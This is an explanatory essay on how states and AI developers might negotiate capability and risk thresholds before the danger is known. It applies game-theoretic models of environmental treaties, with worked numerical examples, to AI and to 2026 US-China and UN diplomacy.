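# Negotiating AI capability and risk thresholds while the size of the danger is still being learned

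## Thresholds, treaties and evidence that arrives late

A threshold agreement commits states or companies to act once some measurable quantity reaches a stated level. Climate agreements use temperature, fishing agreements use the size of the fish stock, and a growing number of governments would like to use the capability of artificial intelligence (AI). With AI, the parties have to choose the level before anyone knows where serious harm begins. The evidence they need may appear only once the dangerous system exists and many people have copies of it, or once it has done the damage. A threshold set too high protects nobody, while with one set too low, the parties give up useful technology for nothing and some of them will look for a way out of the agreement.

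Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since about 1990, mostly in the context of pollution, climate or fisheries. They have built formal models, run laboratory games with money at stake and examined treaties that worked or failed. Very little of this work concerns AI directly.

### The danger and the line

People use "threshold" for two levels. The danger threshold is the actual level of emissions or AI capability beyond which severe harm becomes likely, and it may be unknown. The agreed threshold is the level negotiators choose as the point where an obligation in an agreement begins, and it may lie above or below the danger threshold.

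In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set an agreed threshold by undertaking to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. The Greenland ice sheet has a danger threshold, beyond which its loss becomes self-sustaining because melting lowers the surface into warmer air. *Exceeding 1.5°C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points* (Armstrong McKay et al., 2022) gives a best estimate of 1.5°C for that threshold, with a range of 0.8°C to 3°C. Because this range extends both below and above 2°C, governments could meet their target and still lose the ice sheet, or narrowly miss the target without losing it.

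Suppose two governments agree that a developer must hold back any AI model that can guide a person with no training in biology through eight of the ten steps in making a known pathogen. This agreed threshold may differ from the danger threshold, which is the amount of help at which such people would begin to succeed. The danger threshold depends on things that no test of the model measures, such as who can get into a laboratory, how much of the work is manual skill and how many people try. It might be six steps or fewer, or even a model that covers all ten could be harmless because untrained people keep failing at the lab work.

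Agreed thresholds for AI can be defined by capability, risk or training compute. A capability threshold specifies something a system can do, as in the pathogen example. A risk threshold specifies a probability and severity of harm, for instance no more than one chance in ten thousand per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. A compute threshold specifies the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A regulator can calculate that number before training starts, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Company safety frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, while some laws and most proposals to cap training runs use compute.

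### Why a treaty has to enforce itself

When one state limits a dangerous activity, every state becomes safer, including those that continue it. Each state therefore has a reason to free-ride, leaving the restraint to others. Suppose there are ten identical states, and each one that restrains itself loses 3.5 units but gives every state, itself included, 1 unit of extra safety. If all ten restrain themselves, each gains 10 units and loses 3.5, which leaves 6.5. A state that quits while the other nine continue their restraint gets 9. Every state has the same incentive to quit, and if all ten do, none of them gains anything.

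A court can hold people within a country to a bargain like this, but no court or police force can reliably do the same to a powerful state, and most treaties allow members to withdraw after giving notice. A lasting treaty therefore has to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that each member prefers to keep. Economists usually look for a stable coalition, a group of signatories that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In the example, the stable coalition has four members. When four states restrain themselves, each gets 4 minus 3.5, or 0.5. If one leaves, the other three are better off ending their restraint too, so the leaver ends up with zero. An outsider has no reason to join, because it already gets 4 and would get only 1.5 as a fifth member. The ten states together get 26 units, compared with 65 under full cooperation.

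Restraint is easier to sustain when fewer parties matter. With two states and a cost of 1.5, both restrain themselves, and if either stops, the other does too. AI may be closer to this case. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponise AI lies in two countries and a limited number of companies, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

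But the example also leaves out much that makes AI harder. Leaving an AI treaty might let a country overtake its rival, whereas leaving a climate treaty saves it money. US President Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). The coalition of two also holds only if each side notices when the other cheats. The same article lists the difficulty of detecting cheating among the main obstacles to AI arms control, because AI is a general-purpose technology with both civilian and military uses.

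Governments can encourage others to join an agreement by penalizing those that stay outside. In November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies and states should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety he had launched that month, as a condition of access to markets, dpa-AFX reported. The ozone treaties restricted trade with non-members for the same purpose.

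Two more terms have narrower meanings in this literature than in ordinary speech. "Learning" means that the truth about the harm becomes known. Its timing matters relative to two decisions, first whether to join a treaty and then how much restraint to practise. With no learning, the truth becomes known only after both decisions. With partial learning, states find out after deciding whether to join but before deciding how much restraint to practise. With complete learning, they know before making either decision. "Commitment" is a party's ability to bind itself now to conduct that it may regret once it has learned more.

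A government that remains free to change its commitments can respond to bad news about AI, but it can also use good or ambiguous news as a reason to leave an agreement. A binding commitment would make it a more reliable partner but might hold it to the wrong threshold. For AI, complete learning looks like the least realistic of the cases, at least for the worst harms, because the most convincing evidence of a catastrophic capability would come from a system that already has it.

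### Severity, distribution, location

Uncertainty about severity means not knowing how large a harm would be, where the harm would be the same for every party. If a highly capable AI system escaped human control, the result might be a few weeks of disrupted networks or something far worse, and nobody can yet give well-founded odds. In the ten-state example, the uncertain quantity is the benefit of restraint, which was set at 1.

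Distributional uncertainty means not knowing which parties will gain or lose from an agreement. Governments have raised this concern about AI, although many sound more suspicious than uncertain. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation helped negotiate the Global Digital Compact, a UN framework on digital cooperation. She told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that developing countries had pushed back against talk of AI safety at the time because they wondered whether it was a way to deny them access. Pakistan similarly warned at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

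US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). A state that is sure of its lead can work out whom a limit would hurt. It is less clear that anyone can say who will be ahead in five years, when a long-lived treaty would still have to hold.

Uncertainty about location means not knowing where the danger threshold lies. It differs from uncertainty about severity. A group may be certain that there is a cliff and that the fall would kill them, but not know whether the edge is one step away or fifty. Greenland and the pathogen test are both examples of uncertainty about location.

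Scholars have long disagreed about whether uncertainty helps states reach agreement. The political scientist Oran Young argued in *International Governance* (1994) that it does, because negotiators who cannot foresee how a rule will affect their own country have a reason to choose one that any country could tolerate, and less reason to fight over shares. The economist Richard Cooper argued nearly the reverse in *International Cooperation in Public Health as a Prologue to Macroeconomic Cooperation* (1989). He held that states do not accept definite costs for doubtful benefits, and used the control of epidemics as his case. European governments first met to discuss common rules against cholera in 1851, but they disagreed about how the disease spread, and so about whether quarantine was worth the loss of trade. They settled on effective common measures only around the end of the century, when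 medical science had largely established how it spread.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Young describes negotiators who do not know who will benefit, while Cooper describes negotiators who do not know whether the remedy works or how much good it would do. Both could be right, and an agreement on AI would face both kinds of doubt. War on the Rocks takes a view close to Cooper's, arguing that deep uncertainty about the military value of AI, together with the pace of innovation, is likely to make great powers reluctant to accept any constraint. If that is correct, the cholera precedent is discouraging, because agreement took about half a century even though governments had a steady supply of outbreaks to learn from.

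### What states were negotiating in late 2026

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. According to Bessent, they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. None of these commitments, as the two governments and the press have described them, contains a threshold.

In September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping then met at the White House. The American readout, quoted in War on the Rocks, announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to the article, these arrangements would not restrain either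 country's development and include no means of verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow.

The incident channel does have a trigger, but it applies after an AI system has broken into something or otherwise gone wrong, whereas a capability threshold is meant to apply before that. The term "incident" may also be left undefined. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked if the text would specify whether it covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, in comments carried by The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

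In a speech on 10 November, Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This is the part of the bilateral talks that comes closest to groundwork for a capability threshold, because two governments that want to write one down need tests that both accept. They would still have to choose the score that marks the threshold and say what happens when a model reaches it.

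Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* pointed out that neither government has explained publicly how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have also yet to decide which operations count as major. The rule governs how AI is used and would apply to weak and strong systems alike, so it does not require anyone to know how capable a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

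Neither government has shown any wish to slow down. Roytburg quotes a post about AI that Trump wrote on the morning of the September summit: "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." VOA reported that in Shenzhen he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Bessent said the military understanding would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

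The evidence on China is thinner, since part of it is Trump's word. Xi, speaking beside Trump at the White House, talked about developing AI for good and keeping it under human control. But China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", which is hard to reconcile with wanting limits. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

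Thresholds appear in the wider diplomacy, but so far without definitions. On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. Its 22 original signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not say which capabilities, or who would measure them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) observed that governments would have to negotiate those details, and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. Under the proposal, crossing a threshold would only oblige states to meet. That might make a threshold easier to agree on, because states would lose little by setting it low.

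Macron's Paris Call followed in November. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and early warning of serious incidents, and the developers among them also promised mechanisms to shut systems down. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, 2026) summarizes the Call but mentions no level of capability at which a developer would have to use these mechanisms. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed; the French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked effective means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

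Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to see that the work is finished. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the outcome as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

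The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter of September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested to the Security Council that states begin with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A ban on a use, like the Shenzhen understanding, avoids the question of where the danger threshold lies only until the parties ask which models are capable enough to need safeguards against that use.

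Weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not agreed on any such list, and the longest-running talks on a related subject had just stalled. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, in a forum where every member must consent. In November 2026, nearly 100 countries pressed to adopt binding rules quickly. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and that the conference gave itself two more years to draft proposals that may be optional.

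## Not knowing how severe the harm is: when learning shrinks an agreement

Governments often give missing evidence as a reason to wait. In March 2001 US President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, partly because of "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge". *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) quotes the letter next to a European Commission statement that delay could increase the eventual damage. Neither side raised the possibility that better knowledge might weaken a treaty.

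*Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) concludes that learning how severe the harm is, whether before or after countries join, generally lowers the total welfare that an agreement achieves. Its model simplifies the coalition model from Scott Barrett's *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements* (1994) to one yes-or-no decision per country and adds uncertainty about severity.

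### The smallest coalition worth having

There are N identical countries, and each chooses a level of pollution q, which is either 1 (pollute) or 0 (abate). Polluting is worth 1 to the country that does it. Every unit of pollution, whoever emits it, costs every country an amount γ. If Q is the total pollution of all countries, each country's payoff is

q − γQ

The number γ measures severity. It is the harm that one country's pollution does to any single country, divided by the benefit the polluter gets. Kolstad and Ulph set that benefit to 1 and assume that γ lies between 1/N and 1, where N is the number of countries. No country abates by itself, because it would give up 1 to spare itself only γ, which is less than 1. But a unit of pollution does Nγ of harm worldwide, which is more than the benefit of 1, so the countries would be better off if they all abated. Their payoffs would then add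 up to zero, whereas if they all pollute, the total is N(1 − γN), which is negative. The ten-state example given earlier is the same model in different units. A state there gives up 3.5 to provide a benefit of 1 to every state, so γ is 1/3.5, or about 0.29.

Each country first decides whether to join the agreement, and then all countries choose whether to pollute. Members choose together to maximize their total payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. Solving such a game starts with the last stage.

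Suppose n countries have joined. The outsiders pollute, as they would have anyway. When a member pollutes, the coalition gains 1 and its members together lose nγ. So the members abate if nγ is at least 1, or equivalently if n is at least 1/γ. With fewer members, the coalition's best policy is to keep polluting, and the agreement does nothing. If the members abate, each gets −γ(N − n), and each outsider gets 1 more than that.

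The decision to join depends on n*, the smallest whole number that is at least 1/γ. If the coalition has more than n* members, the rest will still find it worthwhile to abate after one leaves. The leaver gains 1 and loses only γ from its own extra pollution, so it leaves. If the coalition has exactly n* members, one departure makes it too small, and the others start polluting again. The leaver would then gain 1 but lose n*γ, which is at least 1, so leaving brings no net gain. No outsider wants to join either, because it would give up 1 to save γ. The stable coalition therefore has n* members.

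The stable coalition gets smaller as the harm increases. It has ten members when γ is 0.11 and two when γ is 0.51. Members stay only because the others would stop abating if one left, and that is true only in the smallest coalition for which abating is worthwhile. If the harm is severe, two countries have enough reason to abate for their own sake, so a third can leave without ending their effort.

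Total welfare with a stable coalition is (N − n*)(1 − γN), so the coalition achieves a share n*/N of the gain from full cooperation. With 20 countries, that share is half when γ is 0.11 but only a tenth when γ is 0.51. The two-country coalition at the higher γ still does more good in absolute terms, 18.4 units compared with 12, because each abating country prevents much more harm. Barrett and other early writers were similarly pessimistic. Kolstad sums up their work as finding that agreements have either few members or many members and little to gain.

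### Three times for the news to arrive

Kolstad and Ulph then let γ take one of two values, low with probability p and high otherwise. The value is the same for every country, and all of them know the odds. Abating is worthwhile for the world at either value. When countries learn the value, they all learn it exactly and at the same time. They are risk-neutral, so they care about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary. Kolstad's 2007 paper, *Systematic uncertainty in self-enforcing international environmental agreements*, had already compared no, partial and complete learning in this setting, but mainly for their effect on membership. The joint paper adds their effect on welfare.

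The following example is invented. There are 20 countries, and γ is equally likely to be 0.11 or 0.51, so its average is 0.31. With no agreement, all 20 countries pollute, and expected total welfare is 20 × (1 − 20 × 0.31), or −104.

Without learning, countries base every decision on the average value of γ, 0.31, because payoffs change in proportion to γ. Since 1/0.31 is about 3.2, four countries join and abate. The other sixteen keep polluting, and expected welfare is −83.2.

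With complete learning, countries know γ before they decide whether to join. If γ is low, ten join and welfare is −12. If it is high, only two join and welfare is −165.6. Average welfare is −88.8. Average membership is six, more than the four who join without learning, yet the world is worse off, so the number of members is a poor measure of how good a treaty is here.

Partial learning, where countries find out γ after they join but before they choose whether to pollute, turns out worse still. With no learning, four members would have held together. With partial learning, those four abate if γ is high but pollute if it is low, because four are then too few to make abating worthwhile. If γ is high, a member that leaves gains 1 − 0.51, since the other three still abate (3 × 0.51 is more than 1). If γ is low, it loses nothing by leaving, since everybody pollutes either way. Members therefore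 leave until only two remain. Those two abate if γ is high and pollute if it is low, and expected welfare is −94.8.

| | Members, equal odds | Welfare, equal odds | Members, 90% chance of low harm | Welfare, 90% chance of low harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | −104 | 0 | −40 |
| No learning | 4 | −83.2 | 7 | −26 |
| Complete learning | 10 or 2 | −88.8 | 10 or 2 | −27.4 |
| Partial learning, small coalition | 2 | −94.8 | 2 | −38.2 |
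| Partial learning, large coalition | not stable | – | 10 | −20 |
| Full cooperation | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The right-hand columns show an exception. Ten members would abate whatever the news, and if one of them left, the remaining nine would stop abating in the good case, because 9 × 0.11 is just under 1. The leaver would then lose 1.1 in the good case and 0.51 in the bad one, in exchange for a certain gain of 1. At equal odds its expected loss is about 0.81, so it leaves. If the chance of low harm is 0.9, its expected loss is 1.04 and it stays. A ten-member coalition is then stable and worth −20, better than the −26 that countries get with no learning. (In print, Kolstad and Ulph's Proposition 4 gives this coalition the membership that belongs to high harm. Their welfare formula and the argument around it make clear that they mean the larger number.)

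The exception holds only under narrow conditions. In the example, the chance of low harm must be above about 0.83. Even then, the two-member coalition is also stable, so the countries might end up in that one instead. The exception also depends on rounding. If the low value were exactly 0.10, a country that left would lose exactly 1 when harm was low, and the ten would stay together only if low harm were certain. *International Environmental Agreements with Uncertainty, Learning and Risk Aversion* (Finus, Pintassilgo and Ulph, 2014) drew parameter values at random and found that the chance of low harm was too small for the exception in about 96% of cases.

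### Why information can hurt a group

A single decision-maker cannot expect to lose by learning more, because it can always ignore the news and do what it would have done anyway. (How much it should do before the news arrives is a harder question. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for centuries, which is a reason to cut early, but money sunk into cutting emissions is hard to recover too, and Kolstad and Ulph describe the economic literature on precaution as ambiguous.)

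Countries in a group do not have this protection. A government that refuses to read the report still has to deal with others that have read it and will join or stay out accordingly. In the example, good news brings in six more members than there would have been. Each is worth 1.2 units to the world, since its pollution would have done 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 units of damage and produced a benefit of 1. Bad news drives away two members, each worth 9.2. Learning therefore shifts effort to the case where it matters less, and the world gains 7.2 in the good case but loses 18.4 in the bad one. At equal odds that is an expected loss of 5.6, which is the whole difference between −83.2 and −88.8.

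Kolstad and Ulph also assume that abating is best for the world at either value of γ, so a world government would do the same thing whatever it learned. They chose this deliberately, to isolate the effect of news on membership. But it removes the usual benefit of information, which is helping to choose the right policy, so their result covers only the harm that news can do when nobody needs it for that.

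Economists already knew that information can do harm. Kolstad and Ulph mention Jack Hirshleifer's 1971 work in financial economics. A standard illustration of his point is fire insurance, which nobody can buy once everyone knows whose house will burn down. The new finding was that the same effect can occur when countries form a treaty.

Kolstad and Ulph rank the cases by treating the coalition's size as exactly 1/γ, without rounding up to a whole number. Welfare then falls faster and faster as γ rises, so the average of a good and a bad outcome is always worse than the outcome at the average γ. Larry Karp pointed out in 2012 that the true function, which moves in steps, does not have this shape. Finus and colleagues accept the point and report that no ranking of complete and no learning holds for all values.

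Cases where complete learning does better are easy to find. Suppose there are still 20 countries and the high value is still 0.51, but the low value is 0.24 and has a probability of 0.6. With no learning, three countries join and welfare is about −101.3. With complete learning, either five or two join and expected welfare is about −100.4. The difference is tiny, though, and would be large only if the steps happened to fall in the right places. Complete learning therefore tends to lower welfare in this model, but is not certain to. There was little evidence from more realistic models when Kolstad and Ulph wrote. They cite one early attempt with an empirical climate model, which they say gave their finding "some limited support".

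### Members for good, or members for now

A treaty usually outlasts one round of decisions. Ulph (2004), in *Stable International Environmental Agreements with a Stock Pollutant, Uncertainty and Learning*, modeled two periods and a pollutant that accumulates, so damage depends on what countries emit in both. Any learning happens between the periods. He compared fixed membership, where countries commit to both periods at the start, with variable membership, where they decide again in each period.

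When membership was fixed, learning led to at least as many members and at least as much global welfare as no learning, unless expected damage and the uncertainty about it were both high. When membership could vary, learning raised membership in the second period but lowered global welfare. In the one-period model, complete learning likewise leads more countries to sign on average and lowers global welfare.

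The first result fits less well. Kolstad and Ulph treat fixed membership as the two-period counterpart of partial learning, which nearly always gives the worst outcome in their model. They describe the conclusions of the earlier papers as broadly similar, but Ulph's earlier results for fixed membership were distinctly more favourable to learning. One possible reason is that countries in his model make half of their emission decisions before any new information can arrive, whatever the membership rule.

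Ulph found that variable membership produced higher global welfare than fixed membership for most parameter values, even though learning does some harm when countries can come and go, so that harm is not a reason to lock members in. In a companion paper, *International environmental agreements, uncertainty and learning*, Ulph (2002) let the damage from each unit of pollution depend on how much had already built up, and his results barely changed. He also found that with variable membership, the prospect of learning later had almost no effect on how many countries joined now. If that holds for other treaties, an announced research programme is unlikely to keep governments from signing in the meantime.

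### Choices by degree

The premise that a country can only pollute or abate may be the most consequential, though it looks the most harmless. In *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) instead let each country choose how much to abate. A country's payoff is γ times the total abatement of all countries, minus half the square of its own abatement, so each further unit costs more than the last.

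An outsider then abates by an amount γ, and each member of a coalition of three abates by 3γ. A member's gain and loss from leaving both grow with the square of γ, so severity does not affect whether it leaves. The stable coalition has three members whether the harm is mild or terrible, and news about severity cannot shrink it. The news does let countries match their effort to the harm. Without it, they do too little if the harm is high and too much if it is low, and because costs rise steeply, these mistakes do not cancel out.

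The ranking therefore reverses when the uncertainty is only about severity. Partial and complete learning give the same expected payoffs, which are higher than those without learning. With the values from the earlier example, 0.11 or 0.51 with equal probability, the formula gives a total payoff about 42% higher with learning than without.

Even so, the treaty contributes little. With 20 countries, the coalition of three achieves about 3% of the gain that full cooperation would bring over no cooperation. In this version, 20 informed countries with no treaty do better than 20 uninformed ones with a three-member treaty, so information helps more than the agreement does.

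Which version is more realistic depends on the obligation. If countries are choosing whether to build something, the two-valued model is close. If they are choosing how much to spend on making it safe, Finus and Pintassilgo's model describes the choice better, and waiting for evidence harms the treaty much less.

### Fear of the worst case

Most governments would probably pay to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, and climate damage is hard to insure because it hits everyone at once. So Finus and colleagues returned to the two-valued model and made countries risk-averse. A country's utility is now its expected payoff minus α times the standard deviation, which measures how widely payoffs spread. A higher α means more risk aversion.

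With no learning, countries behave as though γ were higher than its average. In the running example the standard deviation of γ is 0.2, so a country with an α of 1 acts as if γ were 0.31 + 0.2 = 0.51, its high value, and only two countries join. Complete learning is now better, because two countries still join if the news is bad, but ten join if it is good. Finus and colleagues show that complete learning is better in general above some level of risk aversion.

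They also report a second reversal. If α is high enough (above 3.45 in the example), every country abates by itself when it does not know γ, and learning becomes harmful again because it would end this caution. This result is hard to believe, because polluting leaves a country better off by 0.89 if γ is low and by 0.49 if it is high. A country that abates on its own gives up a gain it would get in either case, only because the size of the gain varies. This behavior is an artifact of subtracting the standard deviation and does not describe prudence. The first reversal does not depend on it and seems much more reliable.

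The original result is therefore harder to use for more severe disasters. It is strongest for governments that judge a possible disaster by its average harm across the possible outcomes, and governments are less likely to do that when the disaster could be worse.

### Members who look further ahead

In the example, a country that leaves a coalition of five expects the other four to keep their agreement, and they do. But the standard test of stability assumes that every country looks only one departure ahead, even if more departures would follow. Kolstad describes two alternatives. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed that the whole agreement ends if any country leaves, which can keep every country in. Kolstad notes that this threat may not be credible, since the remaining members would do better to keep some agreement. Other economists have used farsighted stability, where a country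 thinking of leaving considers where the chain of departures will end.

The claim that news shrinks agreements depends a good deal on members being short-sighted. Suppose members look ahead, and let γ be 0.31 with no learning, so that four members are stable as before. If one country leaves a coalition of eight, the remaining seven cannot hold together, and the coalition shrinks to four. The first leaver gains 1 but loses 1.24 because four more countries pollute, so it stays, and eight is stable too. So are 12, 16 and 20. The same reasoning makes 20 stable when γ is known to be 0.11 or 0.51, so all the countries can hold together with or without the news, and complete learning causes no loss. The full coalition is stable in all three cases only because 20 is a multiple of two, four and ten, and the small coalitions remain stable as well.

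Asking less of its members can also make a coalition larger. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* studies *shallow* commitments, under which signatories cooperate only in part. With such commitments, a coalition can grow large even from a small start, and broad, shallow, short-lived agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep, long-lasting ones. The result concerns the size of a coalition and not what its members know, but it counts against assuming that coalitions must always stop at two or four members.

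Kolstad and Ulph's remaining assumptions are that countries are alike and that news is public and conclusive. They say that their pessimistic results hold when each country's damage is independent of the others', although news about who gains and who loses creates other problems. News that is neither public nor conclusive may do a different kind of harm. Kolstad describes a 1988 study in which Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett used ten models of the world economy to examine what would happen if governments coordinated their policies using the wrong model. The governments could end up worse off than with no agreement. In the coalition model, by contrast, countries that learn nothing still agree on the odds.

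### How far this fits AI

Suppose first that the parties are two equal governments, roughly the situation Guterres described when he said that two countries hold the capacity to weaponise AI. Continuing to develop more capable systems takes the place of polluting, and γ is the harm that one government's development does to each of them, relative to what it gains by continuing. For every γ between ½ and 1, the stable coalition has two members. Learning that the harm is worse, within this range, cannot drive either government out, because no coalition would survive its departure. The effect that Kolstad and Ulph found requires at least three parties.

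With two equal governments, learning γ can only help in this model, because governments that know γ always do what is best for them jointly. When γ is below ½, restraint would leave them worse off even jointly, so they continue. When γ is above 1, each would stop for its own sake. Suppose γ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. If they don't know which, they act on the average of 0.55, restrain themselves and get zero. If they find out first, they restrain themselves only at 0.9, continue at 0.2, and gain 0.3 each on average.

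Guterres also named a limited number of companies, and when companies are the parties, learning can again make the outcome worse. With six equal developers and a γ equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, three developers restrain themselves if there is no learning, and total welfare is −4.2. With complete learning, five restrain themselves if γ is 0.2 but only two if it is 0.6, and expected welfare falls to −5.3. Bad news might therefore wreck a deal among developers more easily than a deal between two governments.

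The example of the two governments deliberately drops Kolstad and Ulph's premise that restraint is right whatever the truth turns out to be. People disagree about that premise in the case of AI. The private gain from continuing is large, which makes γ low. If the harm also proves mild, stopping leaves everyone worse off. Evidence can therefore help governments decide whether to stop at all, a use that the climate model leaves out.

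The size of the gain causes a different problem. In the model, a country gains 1 by continuing, whether or not the others continue. With AI, a government may gain far more by continuing while its rival holds back, since it could take the lead, and part of that gain is the rival's loss. Members in the model also have time to see that someone has left before they decide what to do, which keeps the two governments in the example from leaving. If a developer can train a system in secret, it may be well ahead before anyone responds, and learning the severity earlier or later doesn't solve that.

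The assumption that everyone shares the harm fits a system that escapes human control, provided both governments believe it could happen to them. It fits an AI-assisted cyberattack less well, because such an attack can ruin one country and leave the other untouched. The binary choice fits a cap on training runs, since a developer either starts a run above the limit or does not. Spending on tests, security and monitoring varies by degree, so the version with continuous abatement is a better guide there. The assumption that news is public and perfect fits worst, because developers see most of the evidence first and governments could read the same test result differently.

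Finally, the one-period model assumes that countries with complete learning lose no time finding out how severe the harm is. In practice, AI developers keep working while governments study the danger, and nobody can recall a dangerous model once enough people have copies. In the example with two governments, the news is worth 0.3 to each of them. If the expected harm to each from waiting is greater than that, they should agree on restraint before they know the severity, even though knowing it would have improved the agreement.

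## Not knowing who will gain or lose: the veil of uncertainty

In Kolstad and Ulph's model, countries learn how severe the harm is, and what they learn is the same for all of them. But evidence can also show which parties will gain from an agreement and which will lose. The case for signing before the evidence arrives is stronger when it can do this, because afterwards the parties that stand to lose will know it.

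Negotiators are behind a veil of uncertainty when they cannot tell how a rule will affect their own side. Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan coined the term in 1985, according to *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010). The term resembles the "veil of ignorance" in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), a thought experiment about which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own class or talents. People who try Rawls's exercise have to pretend not to know these things, whereas negotiators behind a veil of uncertainty really do not know how a rule will affect them. They still act in their own interest, and the veil lasts only until there is evidence of who will gain or lose.

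The argument that the veil helps an agreement, which Oran Young made informally, has four premises:

1. Restraint by everyone would leave the parties better off in total.
2. Before the evidence arrives, no party has a reason to expect a smaller share of that gain than the others.
3. A party joins if it expects to do at least as well inside the agreement as outside.
4. The evidence will show some parties that their share is small, and those parties would do better outside.

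If all four hold, an agreement has more members when the parties sign early, but they may not stay. A party that signed behind the veil and then finds itself among the losers has the same reason to leave as a party that never signed had to stay out, so the argument also depends on some form of commitment.

### Three countries and a fixed total

Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, turned this argument into a model with three countries. Every unit of abatement benefits all three, but by different amounts. The countries know the total benefit but not how it is divided among them. As in Finus and Pintassilgo's version of the coalition model, each country chooses how much to abate, and its cost is half the square of that amount.

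Suppose a unit of abatement is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third, and nobody yet knows which country is which. Each then expects a unit to be worth 2. If all three join, they choose the abatement that is best for the group, which is 6 units each (1 + 2 + 3), or 18 in total. Each country expects a benefit of 36 and a cost of 18, for a net gain of 18. If one country leaves, the other two cut back to 4 units each and the leaver abates 2, for a total of 10. The leaver expects a benefit of 20 and a cost of 2, so its expected net gain is also 18. In the model, an indifferent country joins, so all three do.

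Now let the countries learn their values before they decide.

| Value of a unit of abatement | Payoff if all three join | Payoff if this country leaves | Payoff with no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

The country with the value of 1 leaves. The other two cannot sustain an agreement, because the one with the value of 2 would get 9.5 inside it and 10 with no agreement. Total welfare is 29, compared with 54 behind the veil. If the values are closer together, say 1.8, 2 and 2.2, the two countries with the higher values form a coalition, and total welfare is about 42. Na and Shin found more generally that all three countries join without learning, while at most two join with complete learning. They concluded that negotiations should start early, and that better scientific information may do more harm than good.

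But the three-country agreement is fragile even behind the veil. Its members do equally well whether they stay or leave, so any small cost of membership would break the agreement. For the same reason, every country whose value is below the average leaves under complete learning, however small the gap.

### More than three countries

Another objection, from Kolstad and Ulph, is that Na and Shin obtained full participation only because their model had three countries. When countries choose how much to abate and all act at the same time, as they do in that model, no more than three join an agreement.

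Finus and Pintassilgo's 2010 paper therefore allowed any number of countries, with values running from 1 up to that number. The coalition has three members without learning, and also with partial learning, since countries still decide behind the veil whether to join. With complete learning and at least four countries, only the two with the most to gain form a coalition. The veil now adds one member instead of bringing in every country. With ten countries, the model gives a total payoff of about 4,326 without learning, 4,268 with partial learning and 3,607 with complete learning. Full cooperation would yield 15,125.

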